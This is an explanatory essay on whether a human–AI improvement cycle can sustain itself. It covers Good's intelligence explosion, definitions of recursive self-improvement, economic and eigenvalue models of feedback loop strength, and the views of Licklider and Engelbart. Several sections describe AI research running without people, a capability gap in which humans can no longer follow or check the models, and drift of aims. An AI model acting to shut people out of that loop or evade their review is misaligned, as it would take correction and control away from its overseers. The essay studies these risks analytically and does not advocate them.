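# Mutual augmentation of humans and AI: could the cycle sustain itself, and what would make it stall or split

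## What mutual augmentation means, and the ways it could fail

Mutual augmentation is a cycle in which people improve artificial intelligence (AI) systems and those systems make people better able to make the next improvement. In a simplified example, a researcher at an AI company has an idea for changing how the company trains its models, the programs at the core of its AI systems. She asks the current model to write the code for the change, run it at small scale and fix any faults. She reads the results, discards most of them and keeps the one change that helped. That change and many like it go into the next model, which can handle longer pieces of work with less checking. She now tries experiments that she would have ruled out a year earlier as too laborious.

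Something close to this already happens at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's own software. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) cites this figure along with the company's admission that choosing which problems matter was still a bottleneck. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers were still in control and used the models mainly as assistants. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The estimate is loose. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to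 3 times, and Anthropic cut from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

The hope for such a partnership is about as old as interactive computing. J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart both wrote plans for it in the early 1960s. Weston and Foerster's *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) revives it under the name co-improvement, in which researchers build AI to do research with people, so that each side raises the other's ability and understanding over time. Mutual augmentation is the cycle itself, which can run whether or not anyone sets co-improvement as a goal.

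### Channels of improvement

People and AI can improve themselves and each other in four ways. People improve AI when they design a model, choose its training data or judge its answers. AI improves people when it takes over the slow parts of their work or teaches them something. AI improves AI when, for example, one model writes or sorts the training data for its successor. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say in *From AGI to ASI* that this is plausibly happening already. People improve people by teaching, publishing and supervising, which research relied on before AI could help.

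Mutual augmentation needs the first two channels, from people to AI and from AI to people. Recursive self-improvement, in the strict sense of AI systems improving the process that produces AI systems without needing people, requires only the channel from AI to AI. But AI systems then have to do all the work, including choosing what to try and judging whether it worked.

Real work is harder to sort. When Claude writes a training script at a researcher's request, the script could count as AI helping a person or as AI helping the next AI. It is more useful to ask who checks the result. Chen and colleagues distinguish a human in the loop, who reviews each change, from a human on the loop, who lets an automatic signal pick the improvements but audits the outcome and decides what to deploy. In a closed loop, nobody reviews anything. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed from 2024 to 2026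 had a human on the loop. That is good evidence about published research but weaker evidence about the leading companies, because outsiders see only what those companies choose to publish about their practice.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The classic argument for a loop without people comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, packed it into three sentences. Spelled out, with one link that he left to the reader, it runs:

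1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. People managed to design this machine, and it is a better designer than they are. So it can design a machine better than itself.
4. The same goes for the machine it designs, and for the one after that.
5. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

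Step 4 depends on the premise that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which the philosopher David Chalmers later named the proportionality thesis. If the gains in design ability shrink from one machine to the next, the series may go on for a long time without the machines becoming much more intelligent.

The steps also leave out how long each redesign takes. Suppose the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last. Then all the later redesigns together take one more year (½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on), and "explosion" is a fair word. If each redesign instead takes twice as long as the last, the machines still keep improving forever, but ten redesigns take over a thousand years. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, asked what returns a mind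 gets when it reinvests its thinking in making better minds, a question whose answer Good had treated as obvious.

In Good's argument, people build only the first ultraintelligent machine, and he expected such machines to design all the later ones. From then on people at most benefit, and Good thought even that would require the machine to be docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

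The argument also begins when a machine is already better than everyone at everything, so it skips the period of mutual augmentation, when machines are better at some parts of research and people at others. Good seems to have known of this period, since in a remark in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* he gives the machine the advantage in routine calculation and man the advantage in imagination. But he didn't expect it to last, because he thought it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

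### What counts as recursive self-improvement

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is newer than Good's argument. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) traces the phrase to a 2007 text by Yudkowsky, who meant something narrow by it. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen recalls that in 2008 Yudkowsky was describing a single AI that rewrites the algorithm it runs on. Lermen objects that people now use the term whenever AI automates AI research, which is a different process with different consequences.

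Current usage is looser still, and it isn't uniform. Two researchers at METR, in a note on their paper *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found three meanings in circulation:

- Any feedback at all from what models can do to how fast models improve. They attribute this use to Andrej Karpathy, Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk, among others.
- Feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, which is Nathan Lambert's use.
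- Full autonomy, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic define the term this way.

Clark himself has used two of these. Cunningham quotes him separating a "maximalist" version, the autonomous one, from a "prosaic" version in which AI companies' productivity speeds up and the speed-up compounds. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, does not extend the term to the prosaic version. In TechCrunch's *RSI is the new AGI* (2026), she says that companies are using AI for as much of their research as they can, but that the classic definition differs because it means "there are no humans needed".

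Whether the cycle at Anthropic already counts as recursive self-improvement depends largely on the definition. On the loosest definition, it does. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) comes close to this definition. It describes recursive improvement that can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and computing infrastructure together, and uses "autonomous" for the stronger case in which people give little direction. On the strict definition, mutual augmentation is a different process, which might lead to recursive self-improvement or might remain competitive with it. The METR researchers stopped using the term for technical purposes and measure the strength of the feedback instead. That seems right, since two people can agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree about whether it has achieved recursive self-improvement.

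### Augmenting a person

"AI improves people's ability" is also ambiguous. It may mean that a researcher has a better tool, and finishes in a day with the model what used to take her a week. It may mean that she has gained knowledge or skill, for example because the model explained why her training runs kept failing and she can now spot the fault without it. Or it may mean that a drug, a genetic change or an implant has altered her brain or body.

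Switch the model off and the difference shows. The tool's benefit goes at once, while the knowledge and the altered brain stay with her. (Implants can straddle the line. One that only relays answers from an outside model is a tool in an unusual place, because its benefit ends when the connection does.)

Most of what AI companies report concerns how people perform while using AI tools. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, The Indian Express reported. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. Even if the estimate is accurate, it covers only work done with the model. It doesn't show whether the same people would now work better or worse without the model than they did before they started using it. They might have learned a great deal from it, or they might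 have lost skills they no longer practise (deskilling).

The cycle can run on better tools alone, since they raise what a team produces. But unless people themselves improve in lasting ways, they will not get much better at their part of the work, such as picking a direction or noticing that a result is too good to be true, while the machine's part improves with every model.

### Stall, capability gap and drift of aims

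In a stall, the loop adds less and less, and progress slows to the rate that outside inputs such as money, chips and new staff can sustain. Suppose a research team spends half its time writing code and half waiting for experiments to finish. A model that makes the coding instantaneous doubles the team's pace. An even better coding model adds nothing, because all the remaining time goes to waiting, and the team has to go back to buying chips to speed up. The METR researchers think bottlenecks such as experiments, data and the computing power for training and running models could make an acceleration fizzle out, though they don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming.

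A capability gap opens when AI improves so much faster than people that they can no longer contribute to its design or follow it. Chess is the usual illustration. *The Rise and Fall of the Centaur* (2026) reports that a human with a computer was the strongest player from 1998 to about 2013, and that the computer has been stronger alone since then. The report is self-published, and its dates deserve some caution. The parallel is also incomplete, because people no longer improve a chess program's play but still write the program, whereas in AI research machines would take over the design work.

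Cunningham quotes milestones that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has proposed for measuring how wide such a gap has become. Adequacy is reached when AI systems can just barely keep a field going without people. At parity, removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing all the people. At supremacy, removing the people would make the field more productive. People can contribute less than AI systems for a long time and still be useful, so mutual augmentation could survive well past parity, but it would end at supremacy.

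Another kind of failure is drift of aims, in which the loop keeps running, perhaps fast, but serves people's considered interests less and less. Improvement is always judged by some measure, and Chen and colleagues concede that their classification records who checks a system against the measure but not whether the measure is still the right one. The index behind METR's estimate for Anthropic, for example, covers tasks that are easy to verify, and METR warns that the index may overstate the real improvement. In a hypothetical laboratory that steers by such an index for ten rounds, the models get better at checkable tasks, the researchers turn to the problems on which the models help most, and those researchers choose what the next model should be good at. By the index, people and AI have both improved every round, but work that nobody can score automatically has fallen behind without anyone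 deciding that it should.

Drift can happen without a capability gap, as in this example, where the researchers understand their models perfectly well. A capability gap can also open between people and machines that share the same aims, though people who can no longer follow the work would have trouble confirming that the aims are shared.

### Two senses of "self-sustaining"

A cycle is self-sustaining in a weak sense if each round leaves people and models able to carry out another, while investors keep paying for more chips and staff. In a stronger sense, it is self-sustaining if progress accelerates even with chips and staff held fixed.

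AI progress so far has had a lot of outside help. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold. Together, these multiply effective computing power by 11.25 a year, and the researchers round this down to 10. If spending stopped growing, the factor would drop to 4.5. If the stock of chips were frozen, growth would come only from better algorithms, and it might be less than threefold because finding them takes experiments that need chips.

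The stronger sense is about what that last factor would then do. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Cunningham quotes, describe a "software-only singularity": on a fixed stock of computing power, AI researchers find better algorithms, which let more AI researchers run on the same chips and find still better algorithms. In symbols, let *A* be the ability of AI systems and *g* a positive constant, and let ability grow according to

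$$\frac{dA}{dt} = g\,A^{1+\varepsilon}$$

If ε is zero, ability grows exponentially at a constant rate. If ε is negative, the growth rate falls as ability rises. If ε is positive, the growth rate rises with ability, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. No real system does that, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend the curve into an S shape well before then, though nobody knows where the bend would come. The sign of ε depends on whether added ability raises research productivity faster than further improvements get harder to find.

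The speed-up at Anthropic doesn't show whether the cycle can sustain itself. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up, but steady growth in compute is still an input from outside the cycle. Nobody has yet tested the cycle with a fixed supply of chips.

### Four views of where the cycle leads

Weston and Foerster expect people and AI to keep improving each other, and think this will be faster and safer than building AI that improves itself. Good's successors expect people to stop being part of the loop once machines do every part of the research better. A writer for IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, argues that people must enhance their own minds and bodies directly to have a chance of competing with machine minds. Sceptics such as Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect the loop to gradually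 stop because AI systems given only their own output converge on the same few ideas.

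## When a two-way loop feeds itself

The four views share the premise that some feedback exists between people and AI, but they differ on how strong it is and how long it will stay strong. Such feedback isn't unusual in technology. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that better computer chips power better tools for designing chips. Even so, the chip industry has needed ever more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate.

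### The Jones model, applied to AI

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a standard model of research in which feedback speeds progress and rising difficulty slows it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to AI. It starts from algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when training a model to a given standard takes less computing power. If this year's methods need a third of the computing power that last year's did, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. By one crude measure, the time needed to train a model to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, algorithmic efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

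The model depends on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If 1% more researchers produce 0.5% more discoveries a year, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5.

Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining" in the stronger sense, with staff and chips held fixed. Progress then accelerates when a 1% higher level of technology raises the rate of discovery by more than 1%. To see why the line falls at 1, suppose algorithmic efficiency stands at 100 and researchers add 10 a year, so it grows by 10%. Now let the same researchers start from 200. If they add 20 a year, growth is still 10%. If they add only 15, growth has fallen to 7.5% and the field is running down. If they add 25, growth has risen to 12.5%, and only the higher level of technology can explain it. (In the equation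 for ability given earlier, this elasticity is 1 + ε.)

In industries from farming to semiconductors, the elasticity is well below 1. Estimates for software and AI algorithms are also below 1 when they include only the direct effect of old ideas on new ones.

AI adds a longer path, which Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms. The strength of a path is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strength of the whole system is the sum over its paths. Write *s* for the direct effect of old ideas on new ones, *c* for the elasticity of AI ability to algorithmic efficiency, and *d* for the elasticity of discovery to AI ability. If *s* is below 1, progress accelerates on fixed chips and staff when

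$$s + dc > 1, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{dc}{1-s} > 1$$

The loop strength is the feedback gain (the top of the fraction) divided by the rising difficulty (the bottom). With *s* at 0.4, *c* at 0.8 and *d* at 0.5, the loop strength is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and growth slows. If *d* rises to 0.9, the loop strength becomes 1.2.

Contrary to what Good assumed, progress in this model can slow down even if AI takes over all of the research, because good ideas keep getting harder to find.

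### What weakens the loop and what adds to it

The elasticities can change as AI improves, and bottlenecks lower them. Besides data and computing power, Cunningham and colleagues name human labour as a possible bottleneck, since it could run short if AI helps with only some parts of research.

Even a strong loop may speed up growth only temporarily. If AI can improve only one of two processes needed to train a model, total efficiency levels off at a limit set by the other. Some improvements also have little room to grow. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% of its potential can at most double its efficiency.

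Holding the supply of chips constant might weaken the loop, since evidence suggests that past algorithmic advances have helped mostly in very large training runs. In an extreme case Cunningham and colleagues describe, a better algorithm adds nothing until someone has enough computing power to use it. But they also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because their supply of chips was growing, and that a laboratory with a fixed supply would look for different ones, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

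The acceleration could also stay narrow. The core loop depends on AI getting better at finding algorithms, a task with fairly quick and clear feedback. It doesn't require AI to get better at medicine or management, so progress in AI research could accelerate while broader abilities improve at their old pace.

Two further channels could strengthen the loop. The first is revenue, since more capable models earn more money to buy chips and data. The second is more efficient ways to run a finished model, which let the same chips support more AI systems doing research, as in Erdil and Barnett's software-only singularity. This second channel adds to the core loop and could lift the total above 1 when the core loop alone falls short, but it looks weak at present. In a METR test that Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They made inexpensive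 gains early, but the gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human labour kept producing gains for much longer.

### How strong the loop is now

To put a number on the loop, Cunningham and colleagues split its strength into three factors and multiply them.

The first is the return to research, or how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort. They assume that both roughly triple each year, which makes the return 1. The second is how much AI ability responds to algorithmic efficiency. In past data, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The third is how much each extra point raises research productivity. They have almost no direct evidence on this, so they calculate the increase needed for the loop strength to reach 1, which is 15% per point. At that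 rate, 7 points would nearly triple research productivity, about enough to replace the yearly tripling of effort from outside.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. On these assumptions, Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research as a whole 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies could not show that AI sped up engineering at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic staff surveyed about Claude Mythos Preview estimated their own speed-up at about fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives about 9% per point. Multiplying this through gives a loop strength of a little under 0.6.

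Three things suggest that even 9% is too high: the fourfold figure is only what staff believed, staff time is only one ingredient of research, and the figure refers to a different model from the one at the end of the 16 points. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which the benefit seems to have been rising, so the figure for the latest models may be higher. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have required a nearly twelvefold speed-up. Anthropic staff did give a figure of about 12 in the informal polls that METR discounted, but that was for the company's most capable internal model, which presumably scores higher and would need an even larger speed-up.

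A bigger problem is the assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates ranging from 1.5-fold a year, for small training runs, to tenfold, for every stage of making a model. If the rate is tenfold and nothing else in the formula changes, the threshold drops to about 7%, so a 9% gain would pass it, while a 1.5-fold rate raises the threshold above 40%. Research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

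In their note for METR, two of the economists describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. The calibration is weak evidence that the loop strength has averaged less than 1 since early 2025, and weaker evidence about its current value.

### If AI did all the research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start from the point where AI can do every task in AI research and the stock of chips is fixed. They use a toy model to compare growth in the number of AI researchers with growth in the work needed to double efficiency. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months,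 and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the infinite series of doublings finishes in 8 months.

In this set-up, the outcome depends on a single number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the cumulative research behind it doubles once. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. In effect, *r* is the return to research that Cunningham and colleagues set at 1. Their other two factors drop out because doubling the software doubles the AI workforce.

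Eth and Davidson take most of their estimates from the research group Epoch AI:

| Field | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

They give image recognition the most weight of these. They then raise the figure because different kinds of improvement multiply together and because efficiency measures don't capture entirely new abilities. That gives a best guess of about 1 to 4 at the time of writing. A fixed supply of chips would mean fewer experiments, so they lower the range to about 0.5 to 2. The adjustments are judgements about as large as the original figure, and 1 is well inside the final range.

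If *r* fell below 1, progress would slow, but AI software could still improve substantially. If software doubles in the first month and *r* is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a total improvement of about thirtyfold in a little under a year. With *r* at 3, the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) finds the historical evidence for an *r* above 1 suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models misspecified, and recommends targeted experiments instead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the standard model counts better software as more AI workers, which implies that enough weak researchers equal one very good one. Its example is that some number of first-year computer science students would outperform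 Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it does per unit of computing.

These doubts also apply to any forecast based on *r*. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate about a 60% chance that full automation would compress at least three years of AI progress into one. But their simulation starts by assuming a 60% chance that progress accelerates.

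### Gains that survive, and the wait between generations

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a closely related threshold by following one extra improvement through successive generations of AI, much as an epidemiologist asks how many people each infected person goes on to infect. In his model,

$$\text{loop strength} = \frac{\text{surviving share} \times \text{potential gain}}{\text{rising difficulty}}$$

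The potential gain is how much a better AI would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. The surviving share is the fraction of that gain that makes it through testing, review and training into the next system. If the potential gain is 1.5, the rising difficulty is 1 and half the gain survives, the loop strength is 0.75. If better review raises the surviving share to 80%, the loop strength rises to 1.2 without any model becoming more capable.

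This matters for mutual augmentation because the surviving share doesn't measure how little people do. A laboratory full of human reviewers can have a high share if they recognise good AI results and adopt them quickly. Full automation doesn't guarantee a high share, because most of the results may still fail when somebody tries to use them.

Burtsev's model also has a delay between an improvement in AI and the faster research that results. The delay doesn't affect whether improvements amplify, but it limits how quickly they do. For a loop strength *R* above 1 and a delay of *τ* years, an extra gain can grow by at most (ln *R*)/*τ* a year, however much money goes in. With a loop strength of 1.2 and a delay of half a year, the gain takes at least 1.9 years to double. Halving the delay would halve this minimum time.

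Money and staff set the base speed of progress, not the strength of the loop. A laboratory that doubles its effort finds improvements twice as fast, but it also uses up the easy ones twice as fast, so the ratio stays the same. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove amplification, and a loop just above 1 can look like ordinary growth for a long time. METR's finding that AI has roughly doubled the pace of improvement at Anthropic doesn't show whether the company's loop is above or below 1. To determine that, Burtsev wants estimates of the gain and the difficulty over several generations.

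He runs scenarios to test how much the loop strength could matter. In his scenario without feedback, AI reaches broad human-level competence in 24 years and superintelligence, far beyond that level, in 96. With weak feedback, where the loop strength by his formula stays below 0.2, these times fall to about 21 and 74 years. In his strongest scenario, AI reaches human-level competence in 4.5 years and superintelligence less than six months later. He chose the settings to show the range of behaviour, so none of these is a forecast. The loop strength ends below 1 in every scenario because he assumes that any one approach to AI has a limit and that difficulty rises steeply near it. A new approach could start the loop again.

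### Several actors

Improvements also spread between organisations, which copy each other's methods and hire each other's staff. Burtsev models this with a matrix. Each entry is the amount by which one actor's improvement raises another's productivity, divided by the rate at which the receiver's own work gets harder. The matrix's largest eigenvalue replaces the loop strength. It is the factor by which a set of improvements grows each round, once each actor's share stops changing.

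Two laboratories can sustain growth together even if each would stall alone. For example, each unit of improvement at one laboratory might produce 0.6 units in its own next round and 0.5 units in the other's. If both start with one unit, each has 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 units in the next round. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three laboratories that are each below 1 on their own share their advances freely and get from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years. Three secretive laboratories take 6.1 years, even though they put in more research effort and one of them starts exactly at 1.

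### People and AI as the two actors

The same arithmetic works if the two actors are AI and people. Burtsev doesn't use his model this way, and the numbers below are illustrative, not measured. They assume that both actors have the same base speed and that there is no delay. "AI to people", for instance, is how much a gain in AI ability raises people's ability in the next round, adjusted for how hard it is for people to improve further.

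| Case | AI to AI | People to people | People to AI | AI to people | Largest eigenvalue | Human gains as a share of AI gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual augmentation | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.01 | 62% |
| Stall | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 31% |
| Capability gap | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.29 | 18% |

The first case starts with one unit of improvement in AI. After one round, 0.7 of it remains and people have gained 0.5. After two, the improvement in AI is 0.74, of which 0.25 came back through people, and the improvement in people is 0.45. From then on both grow by about 1% a round. Without the gains that came back through people, the improvement in AI would have fallen to 0.49 after two rounds and 0.34 after three.

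In the stall, AI is as good at improving AI as before, and people help it just as much. The only change is that people gain less from AI, perhaps because it gives them finished answers and they learn little. That alone makes the improvements shrink by about 15% a round. The first case was already close to stalling. When each actor alone is below 1, the pair amplifies only if the product of the two cross-links exceeds the product of the two shortfalls from 1. In the first case, those products are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition of the same form for two linked branches of AI research.

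In the last case AI amplifies without help. Take people out and the factor is still 1.2, so they now add speed but aren't necessary. Their ability grows too, but they gain less than a fifth as much as AI in every round, and the distance between them widens quickly. (In the first case people also fall behind, but very slowly.)

The model is linear, and Burtsev presents it as an approximation for small changes around the current state. Over a longer period, the entries in the table would change. The case with the capability gap shows this most clearly, because the table keeps the help from people to AI at 0.5 however far behind people fall, though a wide gap would presumably reduce it. The assumptions of equal speeds and no delay also favor people, since a company can train a new model in months and a person takes years to become a good researcher.

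Burtsev's entries can't be negative either, so the model as it stands leaves out deskilling. If AI made people slightly worse, say with an entry of −0.1 instead of the 0.2 in the stall example, the largest eigenvalue would fall to 0.56, below the 0.7 for AI alone. The model also counts every gain on a single scale of ability, without representing what the ability is for, so a loop whose aims drift badly can have the same table as one that serves people well.

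### Money as part of the loop

So far chips have counted as an outside input, but *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes them in the loop. Its model has a network of research sectors, such as software and hardware, in which progress in one raises productivity in others, and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the network and the economic loop together overcome diminishing returns. As with Burtsev's laboratories, a sector whose progress would fade on its own can be part of a network whose progress accelerates.

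In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that software research is fully automated, along with 5% of research in other sectors. Output then heads for infinity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough. Nobody has yet fully automated software research, so the result bears on what might happen after that step, not on whether today's loop sustains itself.

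Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds, based on its researchers' judgement, that each loop alone would keep progress accelerating after automation: about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for making more chips. The researchers expect the combined loops to do better than any one alone.

Evidence for the economic link is thin so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still fund most of the companies' spending. That funding depends on what investors expect AI to earn, so it could stop while the models are still improving.

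### The four views as claims about the loop

Weston and Foerster's case for co-improvement depends on people and AI each improving the other substantially, and continuing to do so. Gains can then build on each other while people keep a good share of them. Weston and Foerster also claim that co-improvement is faster than leaving AI to improve itself. That is harder to achieve, because people's contribution has to outweigh the time lost waiting for them.

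Good's successors think the AI-to-AI entry is the one that matters, and they expect it to pass 1 without human help. The people-to-AI entry then shrinks towards zero. It could even turn negative if human review delays good work, the stage Cotra calls supremacy.

The IEET writer's argument for enhancement concerns people's share of the gains. In the capability-gap case, with all else unchanged, people would match AI's gains only if the entry from AI to people were 1.5 instead of 0.2. The enhancement view amounts to a bet that changes to the brain and body could produce an increase that large and that better tools can't.

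Sceptics such as Salvaggio put the AI-to-AI effect well below 1 and expect it to fall as models train on their own output. If they are right, and people don't make up the difference, the largest eigenvalue is below 1 and the loop stalls.

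## The case that people and AI can keep improving each other

Mutual augmentation can last only if people keep giving AI something it can use and AI keeps making them better at giving it. Writers have defended versions of this idea since the era of room-sized computers, though one of the earliest expected it to hold only for a while.

### Licklider's partnership

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) wanted people and computers to be coupled as closely as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The insect's larvae live and feed in the tree's ovary, so neither can do without the other. Licklider contrasted this coupling with two existing arrangements. In one, the machine merely extends a person's arm or eye, and the person supplies all the direction. In the other, engineers try to automate a whole system, fall short, and leave people to do whatever the machine can't. An AI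 laboratory could slide into the second arrangement without noticing if its researchers took on only the jobs that its current model fails at.

In Licklider's partnership, people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They also step in when something very improbable happens or when the program has no routine that fits. The computer turns hypotheses into models that it can test against data, runs the calculations, plots the graphs and answers questions. It may also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but it has "a clearly secondary status" in those tasks.

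His evidence was a record he kept of his own working hours in 1957. About 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once wanted to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise. Each experimenter had measured the noise differently, so he spent several hours calculating to make the figures comparable, and then saw what he needed within seconds. Even if a machine had done all of that 85% instantly, the same work would have gone a little less than seven times as fast.

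He had observed only himself, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. But he also noticed that he had been choosing what to attempt largely by whether the clerical work was feasible, which a count of hours doesn't capture. A machine that removes the clerical work therefore changes which problems a person takes on, and that gain is not obviously limited to a factor of seven.

Licklider thought the partnership between people and computers would probably not be permanent, and he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years". A study group advising the US Air Force had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. By his reckoning, that left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he said the 15 might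 be 10 or 500. He expected those years to be the most creative in human history.

Machines now do some of the work he reserved for people. For example, he expected a person to remember that somebody did relevant work in about 1947 and which journals might have published it. A language model with a search tool now does this well. Choosing goals has remained human work for longer, and Anthropic still counted the choice of problems among its bottlenecks in 2026.

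### Engelbart's system and the improving of improvement

In Licklider's division of labour, the computer makes the person more productive, but the person doesn't use that productivity to build a better computer. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, added that step. Symbiotic Labs, a group that wants to revive Licklider's idea, quotes Engelbart's definition of augmenting human intellect as raising a person's capability to approach complex problems, "to gain comprehension, and to derive solutions".

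Engelbart's 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, argued that improving human abilities always means improving a whole system, made up of the person, the language in which they frame a problem, the artefacts they work with, the methods they follow, and the training that lets them use the rest. A change to any part can make it worthwhile to redesign the others. Engelbart imagined a writing machine that lets an author assemble a new draft by rearranging passages from old ones. The machine saves some typing, but it has a larger effect on the author's method, because they can now try several structures before choosing one. To show the same effect in reverse, he fastened a pencil to a brick and timed people's handwriting. He suggested that a civilisation with only such pencils would have kept fewer records and developed different ways of thinking.

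If someone switched the writing machine off, the author would lose its speed but keep the habit of comparing structures, at least as long as doing so by hand was practical.

Engelbart also proposed giving the new tools to programmers first, partly because they could use them to build the next ones. He called this bootstrapping, and later described it as three kinds of activity. An organisation does its ordinary work (A), improves how it does that work (B), and improves how it makes those improvements (C). In an AI laboratory, A might be training models, B might be writing software that runs and compares experiments automatically, and C might be checking each quarter which of these tools saved researchers time, so that the laboratory builds better ones in the next.

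A simple calculation, which is not Engelbart's, shows when this arrangement feeds itself. Leave rising difficulty aside. If B proceeds at a constant pace, A's productivity rises in a straight line. If C proceeds at a constant pace, B speeds up steadily and A's productivity grows with the square of time. That is faster but still falls well short of exponential growth, and a fourth layer would only turn the square into a cube. If the people doing C also work with the tools that A produces, however, the chain closes into a loop:

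$$\frac{dA}{dt} = B, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = C, \qquad \frac{dC}{dt} = kA$$

Here *A*, *B* and *C* are the productivity of each activity and *k* is a positive constant. All three now end up growing exponentially. The number of layers of improvement matters less than whether the last layer benefits from the first.

Engelbart's laboratory used the tools it built, and it produced the computer mouse and early forms of linked text and shared on-screen editing, but its progress did not accelerate. Yudkowsky has argued that the feedback loop was too weak because better tools left the users' brains unchanged. The laboratory also tested the idea only briefly, because it lost its funding in the 1970s, and its tools could store and rearrange ideas but couldn't suggest any.

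### What co-improvement asks for

*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, by Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta's research laboratory FAIR, starts from AI that can suggest ideas. In co-improvement, people build the first system and then work with it on every further improvement, and the AI also adds to their abilities outside research. Weston and Foerster call the result they hope for co-superintelligence, in which both people and machines have abilities beyond those they have now.

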